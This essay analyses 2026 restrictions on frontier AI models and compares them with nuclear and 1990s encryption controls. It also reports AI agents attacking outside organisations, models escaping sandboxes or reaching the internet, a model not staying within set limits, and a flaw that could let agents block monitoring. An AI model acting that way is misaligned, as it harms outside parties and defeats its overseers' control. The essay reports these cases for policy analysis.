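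In 1993 the Clinton administration tried a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls with a strong method designed by the NSA, while two government agencies each held half of a key that would let investigators with legal authority listen in. The method was classified, so buyers had to trust the government that it was secure. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could block the investigators' access and keep the strong encryption. Few people wanted the chip, and the plan failed.

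Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, had already made the export rules look unenforceable. In 1991 he released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. The rules allowed the export of printed books, so anyone abroad could buy it and type or scan in the code.

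Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that source code written by a scientist could be protected speech, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no prompt access to a judge. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the case never settled when the state may license code.

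The danger officials cited was real. Ramzi Yousef, who planned to blow up a dozen airliners in 1995, had encrypted some of his files. FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate in 1997 that the spread of strong encryption without access for investigators would eventually devastate their ability to fight crime and terrorism. But the agencies kept much of their evidence secret, and critics complained that officials were in effect arguing "if you knew what we know, you would agree".

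The best answer to that complaint is *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a 1996 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had security clearances and received classified briefings. They concluded that the public could debate the main questions reasonably without the secret material. The report also concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, because it protects banks, companies and power grids as well as criminals. It recommended that the government relax export controls gradually, without abolishing them, and that no law ban any kind of encryption inside the United States.

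The government slowly loosened its controls on exporting encryption. It let companies export 56-bit encryption under certain conditions. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 new rules allowed companies to export most consumer encryption of any strength after a technical review. Lost sales probably did more than arguments about liberty to change the rules, since foreign companies were offering strong encryption products that American companies could not export.

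### The flaws of 2015

Weak encryption remained in use after the rule was removed. In the 1990s, developers had built web servers to offer an "export-grade" option to foreign browsers, and many servers still offered it in 2015, when almost nobody had a legitimate use for it. In March of that year researchers disclosed an attack, called FREAK, in which someone who controlled part of the network could make a modern browser and server use the old 512-bit keys. The NSA's website was among those at risk. Breaking a 512-bit key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing.

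A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes a week-long calculation whose results could be reused to break individual connections in about a minute. The attack could have compromised connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular sites that used encryption. It isn't known whether criminals or spies had found either flaw first.

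Programmers share the blame with the officials of the 1990s, since they could have deleted the old option at any time after 2000. But the rules had required companies to build in the weakness, which threatened Americans as well as the foreigners the NSA wanted to overhear. In the 1990s, no one could easily have counted this flaw among the policy's harms, because it surfaced fifteen years after the policy ended. Weak encryption abroad must have helped American intelligence for some years, perhaps a great deal, but the benefits are just as hard to estimate because the agencies have not published what they learned.

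### Where AI resembles each

| | Atomic energy | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Could people demonstrate the danger? | Yes, from 1945, though not the danger of a particular article or idea | Partly: criminals used encryption, but the predicted collapse of policing was a forecast |
| Was there a physical bottleneck? | Yes: plutonium and enriched uranium | No: anyone could copy the code |
| Who could challenge a decision? | Few people; Oppenheimer faced a closed board, and *The Progressive* a judge with secret evidence | Programmers, companies, academics and courts, mostly in public |
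| Did officials lift the restriction when its grounds failed? | Sometimes, after leaks or decades of delay | Largely, by 2000, but the weakened software remained |

Training a frontier model, like making plutonium, requires resources that a government can find, in this case thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, whereas no improvement in design will let anyone make a nuclear bomb without fissionable material. A finished model is much more like PGP, since anyone with a copy of the weights can send them abroad in hours. The atomic precedent therefore supports limits on large-scale training more than limits on published models or research papers.

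The evidence of danger is similarly mixed. Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but no comparable event has settled whether AI could escape human control, so the evidence for that danger is weaker than the evidence about nuclear weapons was in 1946. The evidence on cyberattacks is closer to that on cryptography in the 1990s, with real cases and disagreement about how much worse things will get. However, encryption is mainly a defensive tool, which is why weakening it made people less safe. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so restricting it could go wrong as the export rules did, or could give defenders time to repair their systems.

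A treaty to halt AI development would also face a version of Baruch's problem of sequence. Two countries could stop training on the same day, and neither would have to give up a stockpile first. But the country that was ahead would stay ahead, and the other might see the treaty as a way to keep it behind. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that many proposals from the 1940s started from the fact that nuclear energy could be used for both peace and war. Negotiators could partly separate these uses by controlling uranium. Separating them would be harder with AI, since the same model may be able to design both a vaccine and a pathogen.

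In 1946 the US government owned nearly everything it wanted to control, because it had paid for the atomic programme. Today, private companies own the leading AI models and employ most of the people who understand them. They therefore have some of the same means of fighting a restriction that Bernstein and the software companies had, and much more money. A government deciding whether a model is dangerous may also have to rely on evidence from the company that wants to sell it. The consultants of 1946 wanted their international authority to do its own research to avoid a similar dependence, and a regulator that can't train or test advanced models itself would have the same weakness.

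## Who restricted AI models in 2026, and on what grounds

Private companies own the leading AI models, and in 2026 they imposed many of the restrictions themselves. In early April Anthropic decided not to sell a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to Tom's Hardware, it gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could prepare before Anthropic released an equally capable model more widely. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) reports that Anthropic had warned that Mythos was good at finding software flaws, which hackers could exploit to threaten critical networks. In November Anthropic still had not released Mythos to the general public.

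The stated reason was to prevent harm to others. Anthropic coerced nobody by refusing to sell, but an organisation left off the list had no one to appeal to.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Machine Herald (2026), a site of machine-written news. Within days, however, OpenAI began offering its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to a small group of vetted teams. Altman may have had a point, since calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity, but a company can also have a good reason for a restriction that helps it commercially.

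Anthropic's warning also gave officials a reason to restrict the company. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads a council that advises President Trump on technology, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos".

### A voluntary scheme

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House had postponed a signing in May over concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive, and it then cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

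Under the final White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and officials may help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licences for new models.

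Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. Ten days later, before they had finished, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. This had the effect that Trump had said he was not authorising, but it did not contradict the wording of the order, which stated only that the order itself did not create a power to require licences.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals anywhere in the world unless it obtained a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary,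 according to Bloomberg's account of his letter, which News Times (2026) relayed.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. BIS regularly sends such letters about chip exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

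It is doubtful that the law allowed it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and applied it to foreigners of every nationality. For people inside the United States, he also had to rely on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as sending it to that person's country. The essay's argument against this has three steps:

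1. A deemed export requires a release of the technology, and BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to it is not a release.
2. People who use Fable send it questions and receive answers. They never see its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
3. Using Fable is therefore closer to renting time on a distant computer, which BIS had treated as a service outside its rules.

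The government could reply that a foreign company might distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version that a computer runs, and the export rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The firm Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

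### What the government knew

Anthropic disputed the evidence. In its June statement, it said that officials had described the weakness only verbally, and that the company had spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. It later reported that less capable models, some from other companies, could do everything described in Amazon's report. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives the administration's account that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

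Both accounts could be true, since a company can be slow to answer a complaint that turns out to be minor. Outsiders couldn't tell whether they were, because the government published neither its evidence nor the standard it had applied.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter dated 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives put twelve questions to Lutnick. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether officials had tested every model against the same standard. They also asked whether officials had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting.

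In July BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave Congress a partial answer (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which was the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He added that no other department had reviewed the order or needed to. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so the order shutting down two models received less review by other departments than a single sale normally does. According to Anthropic, researchers at the same centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, so the order may have been justified, but the researchers' view makes the government's failure to explain the order harder to excuse.

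The best defence of what Lutnick did is the need for speed. If hackers might already have been using the weakness, a month of consultation would have been absurd. But Fable, unlike an open-weight model, ran on computers that Anthropic could switch off at any moment, so waiting a day or two for the company's reply would have exposed people to the danger for only that long.

Restricting the models also harmed security. According to corsummit, more than 300 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter demanding that the government reverse the order because it took the best tools away from people defending computer systems. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, grants in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies, but wants a more transparent process. The cybersecurity leaders' complaint resembles the one against weak encryption in the 1990s.

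### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. He cited the company's progress with officials and its promise to work with them on release standards, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later he withdrew all the controls. GovCon Wire quotes him as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Users regained access to Fable on 1 July, after nineteen days.

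Users got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests in routine programming. Nobody has published an estimate of the protection's value to weigh against this inconvenience to ordinary users.

*Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, published in speechmap, objects on free speech grounds. It calls Fable the first leading model whose refusals the government helped to set, through private negotiation, with no published standard and no way to have the refusals reviewed. The label "prior restraint" recalls the cases about the hydrogen bomb article and Bernstein's encryption program. It fits imperfectly, because Anthropic had already chosen to refuse many of these requests. The objection to the lack of a standard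 is stronger.

Anthropic has proposed such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a way past a model's safeguards on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. The first criterion rightly measures what a model adds to the danger that already exists. Going by Anthropic's own evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored low on it, so a government should want someone other than the companies to settle the final version.

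Just Security reports speculation that the government had a different motive for the June order and had singled Anthropic out. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the administration responded by directing agencies to stop using them. A federal judge blocked that directive on 26 March, according to Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026). The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, joined the Cato Institute and others in filing a brief for Anthropic on 17 June. FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) concerns the Pentagon case, not the order issued five days before it was filed. Nobody has proved that the government singled Anthropic out, but officials can't easily rebut the suspicion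 without giving reasons for the order.

### OpenAI's voluntary delay

OpenAI received no such order. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models to around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had shown the models to officials and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Altman told employees in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reports. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) also covers the memo, in which he called this "not our preferred long term model".

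The Commerce Department's centre tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Altman described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth" in an interview that Fortune (2026) reported.

It is unclear how voluntary this was. OpenAI had been showing officials its plans before the order against Anthropic, so some of the cooperation was probably willing. But Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn him not to release the models without approval, two weeks after shutting down a rival's. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official later told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's claim that he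 approved Fable. Kessler was more candid, telling Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

The pressure on OpenAI did less damage than the order against Anthropic, because it delayed a release instead of taking a product away from people who relied on it. It was also harder to challenge. Legion Legaltech could sue over the order because it came in a dated letter with a legal citation. A company that agrees to a request has no decision to challenge in court, and the customers it turns away have even less basis for a lawsuit.

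By mid-July, CNBC reported, officials were deciding which organisations could have access to the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. The restrictions of April and June differed in who imposed them, though they may look alike to a customer who can't get a model. In April, Anthropic was choosing its own customers, whereas an official answers to an elected president, must obey the Constitution, and can stop every company at once.

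### Restraint after the break-ins

These restrictions all concerned what customers might do with a model, but during the summer models also did harm while their developers were testing them. At the end of July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic then restricted their own work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said the pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and that it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said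 the same month that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it judged to have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyberattack requests. According to an Axios report that month, OpenAI said it would give the full cyber functions only to a small group of testers. Altman had mocked this policy in April. OpenAI applied it to one part of the product and left users nearly everything else, so they lost much less than when Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview.

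Later in September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models and restarted it on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their closed environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI had not known about and a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Like the biologists of 1974, OpenAI paused its own work, learned something relevant to the danger, and changed its methods before resuming.

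The biologists, though, settled their rules at a meeting with journalists present, and a federal agency then took over those rules. OpenAI decided alone when its training was safe enough to restart. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

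A company that stops its own work coerces nobody, so it needs no right of appeal. The people it endangers by starting again are the ones with a grievance. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and none of those organisations had a vote on the restart.

At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits people set for it in internal tests. OpenAI was better placed than anyone to discover this, and it lost sales by acting on it. This is some evidence that companies will restrain themselves even when they lose sales by doing so, at least soon after a danger has embarrassed them in public.

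### Calls for a shared slowdown

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. This problem motivated "Pacing the Frontier", the AI workers' July petition to the US government, and Amodei addressed it on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, a step it could take alone.

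Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Dworkin's forty-hour-week argument depends on developers welcoming a shared limit, and three of the most important now say they would, or something close to it. They risk little by saying so, however, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns. A binding rule would be real compulsion for Meta, and the rule's supporters would have to defend it as protection of other people.

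No government was ready to impose the rule either. Trump said in late September that he would never "stifle" AI, and the voluntary accord he signed with six technology companies covered internal controls and outside auditors. Despite the agreement between Amodei and Altman, the training pauses of 2026 were decisions by individual companies about their own systems.

### Chinese models and American chips

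Chinese developers began restricting their AI models in the autumn. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that by mid-November Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of their new models, and Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. No one had yet ordered the companies to do this, but like OpenAI in June, they acted while the government was signalling what it might do.

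The draft could also limit the use abroad of any model that officials consider "world-leading", whether or not it can be used for hacking. One analyst told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. The proposal therefore combines two different grounds for restriction, protecting people from hackers and denying rivals a good product.

The United States placed a similar restriction on Chinese developers. Since 19 November, a BIS rule has required licences for certain data centres outside the United States that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as closing a loophole, because these companies already could not buy the chips. BIS invited comments on the rule for 60 days. It issued guidance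 on 1 December, and some operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

This was a far more regular procedure than a private letter on a Friday afternoon, but some doubt about authority remains. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it thought it needed legislation. The comments also come after the rule has taken effect.

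US chip curbs may delay Chinese models by many months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the company. Z.AI, also called Zhipu, may release its next flagship in the first quarter of 2027 or later instead of November, partly because American companies are trying to stop distillation. OpenAI's two training pauses, by comparison, lasted weeks. So the measure most likely to slow frontier development by many months restricts companies according to where they are headquartered, and a developer elsewhere is allowed to train the same model with the same safeguards.

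### Kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Kind | Ground | Reasons published? | Could those affected appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Company refusal | Harm to others | Yes | No |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | State order | Harm to others | Not by the government | Yes, in court or by applying for a licence |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | Informal state pressure | Harm to others | Only in general terms | No formal decision to challenge |
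| Training pauses, August and September | Company's restraint of its own work | Harm to others | Yes | Outsiders had no say in the restart |
| Astra's full cyber functions, September | Company refusal | Harm to others | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Company refusal | Harm to others | Through press reports | No |
| Chinese models' cyber functions, autumn | Company restraint under state pressure | Harm to others and national advantage | Partly, in the draft ban | No final rule to challenge |
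| Overseas computing, November | State order | National security | Yes | Comments, licence applications and courts |

None of these restrictions was justified as being for the user's own good, so it is wrong to call them paternalistic. Objections about evidence, authority or fairness may still be strong.

No row describes coordinated restraint either. The closest thing was the companies' work on a common scale for weaknesses in safeguards. They might all use such a scale one day to decide when to act, but the work did not oblige anyone to stop anything.

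### What the incidents changed

At the start of 2026, the worry that AI agents would attack outside systems rested mainly on tests and theory. By the end of the year, several companies had admitted to such attacks or escapes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment belonging to the UK government's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to break into other companies' websites. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Attacks by AI agents and misuse by people are now both definite risks in Mill's sense, so a rule against either doesn't have to rest on a forecast of extinction.

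The incidents support some restrictions much better than others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the models that broke into three organisations belonged to developers running tests, and no customer was involved. The government's June interventions decided who could use finished models, and would not have prevented those attacks or stopped hackers who used a DeepSeek model that anyone can download. The evidence points towards rules on how companies contain their systems during training and testing, but neither the June order nor the November chip rule includes any.

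The incidents should raise an estimate of extinction risk only to the extent that they were more likely if AI is going to kill everyone than if it isn't. To use invented figures, if such break-ins had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now in the first case and a 30 per cent chance in the second, the odds of extinction would triple. The superforecasters' median from 2022 would rise from 0.38 to about 1.1 per cent, and the AI experts' from 3 to about 8.5 per cent. A sceptic who always expected badly contained software to misbehave might put both chances at 90 per cent, and would then have no reason to change their estimate.

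People who disagreed about the risk of extinction in January could read the same incident reports and reasonably still disagree in December. Sceptics would take the risk more seriously if there were evidence about the later steps towards extinction, such as an agent that kept control of outside systems after its developer had tried to shut it down. OpenAI found and stopped its escaped agents, although in July it did not work out that the agents were its own until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

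## How the power to restrict is abused, and the proposed safeguards

People who disagree about the risk of extinction can still agree on some of the ways officials and companies might misuse a power to restrict AI. Governments have misused similar powers many times, and most of the proposed safeguards have been tried, so we can look at how well they worked.

### Emergencies that do not end

If a politician ends a state of emergency and another attack follows, voters will blame that politician for giving up the extra powers. But few voters notice when such powers stay in force too long. The usual safeguard is an expiry date, which makes somebody decide again whether to keep the powers.

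The decision to renew emergency powers often becomes a formality. After terrorists attacked Paris in November 2015, France declared a state of emergency for 12 days. Parliament repeatedly extended it over two years, then moved several of the powers into ordinary law. In the United States, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have spent more than four decades renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the vote, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. The export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June 2026 have a similar history. The law that authorized them lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept them in force by renewing an emergency every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

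In 2004 Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed putting the burden on those who want an emergency to continue. Under his schedule, they would need more and more support:

| Period | Support required |
|---|---|
| About the first week | None: the executive acts alone while the legislature considers the matter |
| The next two or three months | A simple majority of the legislature |
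| The next two months | 60 per cent |
| The next two months | 70 per cent |
| Every two months after that | 80 per cent |

After six or seven months, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency.

South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a 60 per cent vote for a second extension. This rule did not apply during the Covid-19 pandemic because the government declared a "state of disaster" under another law instead of a state of emergency. A minister extended the state of disaster for two years without any such vote.

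The French votes show a different weakness, which is that a threshold based on votes cast is easier to meet when many members are absent. In November 2015 the National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. In December 2016, more than a year after the attacks, it approved another by 288 to 32. That was 90 per cent of the votes cast, enough for Ackerman's highest threshold, but just under half of the 577 deputies, so the extension would have failed even the first threshold if the rule had counted every member. Anyone who adapts Ackerman's schedule for AI should set the thresholds as shares of all members and apply them to any emergency restriction, whichever law the officials cite.

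### Rules that serve the industry

A company with billions of dollars at stake follows every draft of a rule, while most of the people the rule protects never read it. The company also employs the specialists whom officials need to consult. It may use these advantages to weaken the rule or to use it against competitors.

North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board cited public health, but most of the complaints it had received were about the non-dentists' low prices. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that competition law applies to a board like this unless the state actively supervises it. AI companies that helped to write a licensing test could likewise try to exclude open-weight developers, and the danger they cited would be more plausible.

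Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the industry coordination Amodei proposed would require a government exemption from antitrust law. The exemption would remove the safeguard that stopped the dentists. It may still be worth granting, because a shared slowdown could be illegal without it. But it should cover only named safety measures, and government officials should attend the coordination meetings.

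The standard protection against capture is to separate the people who assess a danger from the people who benefit from the result. The best evidence for it comes from Gujarat in India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the three changes were made together, the experiment does not show which mattered most.

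AI companies still choose their own evaluators, and sometimes pay them. In September more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to refuse payment that depends on their findings, and to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, does not meet the second condition. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic's fee, but if it criticised Anthropic, it would be criticising a partner whose products it helps to sell.

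OpenAI chose four assessors, including Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such work may well make the models safer, but it doesn't give the public an independent opinion of them.

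Most of the other evaluators are small nonprofits that need funding. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A levy on developers could pay the evaluators, and a public body could assign them, as in Gujarat. There are too few qualified groups for a truly random draw, but even if the public body had only three to choose from, the company would no longer choose its own evaluator.

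### Secrets that hide mistakes

Officials who can keep their evidence secret can also hide their errors, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its plutonium injections. But they may have good reasons for secrecy, since someone could learn how to misuse an AI model from a full explanation of why it is dangerous. One compromise is to publish a summary of the reasons and let judges with security clearance examine the rest.

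Since 1978 a special US court has reviewed government requests to monitor suspected foreign agents. Its judges see the secret evidence the government submits, but usually hear only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's first presidential campaign. The judges had approved all four applications because they had no way of knowing what the government had left out.

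In some British security cases, a lawyer with clearance sees the secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of the person affected. After seeing it, the lawyer generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission, and so may never learn about an alibi that would answer the charge.

Closed review should work better for AI models than for suspected spies. A suspect who learns what the government knows may flee or destroy evidence, but a developer that learns about a weakness in its own model can fix it. Officials may need to hide how they found the weakness or who is exploiting it. They rarely have a good reason to hide the weakness itself from the company they are ordering to act.

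The reasons for secrecy also expire sooner. Software researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. A government could disclose the evidence for a restriction on a similar schedule, and ask a judge for more time if necessary. This schedule would suit a trick for getting past one model's safeguards, which is harmless once the developer has blocked it everywhere, but not a recipe for a pathogen, which stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the model.

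### Orders aimed at particular targets

A vague safety rule lets an official punish a critic or help a friend. In 2023 China issued measures on generative AI that are meant to protect national security and citizens' rights. According to Allen and colleagues, the measures also require AI services to reflect socialist core values and avoid content that subverts state power. An official who dislikes a chatbot's political answers can therefore restrict it under the same rules as a chatbot that gives away personal data.

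Stating in advance what triggers a restriction makes abuse harder. Raman and colleagues quote a test from the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether someone has crossed a threshold. If only the official who issues an order can make that assessment, the threshold offers no protection against abuse. The June order against Anthropic would have failed the test because it rested on a standard that nobody outside the government had seen.

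A government can also write a general rule so that it applies to only one company, and even a fair rule can affect companies unequally. For example, an order to switch off two equally dangerous models would hurt only the developer that had not let people download its model, because people could keep running their copies of the other one. Officials can at least publish the test results for comparable models, so that people can see whether the restricted model was the most dangerous or just the easiest to restrict.

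A right of appeal helps only if appeals are decided quickly. In 1965 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state film censor had to approve a film promptly or go to court and prove that the First Amendment did not protect it. This shifted the burden of delay from the distributor to the censor. Maryland rewrote its law to comply, and its board continued to censor films until 1981. The safeguard made censorship fairer and faster without ending it, and supporters of AI restrictions should want roughly the same from an appeal.

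Compensation gives officials a reason to restrict no more than they need to. Governments that slaughter healthy animals to stop an epidemic commonly pay the farmers, which also encourages farmers to report disease. This can be expensive, as when Britain paid farmers more than £1 billion during the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. A government that had to replace an AI company's lost sales might hesitate to act against a real danger, so it would be better to compensate customers who depended on the tool, as Nozick's principle suggests. Developers should also have a claim if a reviewer later finds that their model had not met the published trigger.

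### Experts who agree because someone chose them

When an agency consults ten experts and they all agree, they may be right, or the agency may have chosen people who already shared an opinion. Inviting critics may not solve this problem, because the choice of critics can be biased too. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet military power from the same secret evidence. The organisers chose people who already thought the CIA was complacent. When Team B found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one secretly. Much of its assessment later proved exaggerated. A review of an AI restriction should therefore include one group that argues for a stricter measure and another that argues for no restriction.

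The agency should also record dissent and predictions before anyone knows the outcome. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported to Congress that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the same report. The bureau was right, and investigators could later prove that it had disagreed at the time, but the United States still invaded Iraq five months after the report.

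Predictions are harder to check once a restriction is in force, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. But officials could write down predictions about things the restriction doesn't affect, such as whether independent testers will reproduce a weakness within a month, or whether three other models will have the same capability by the end of the year. If an adviser kept getting such predictions wrong, the next official would have a reason to replace them.

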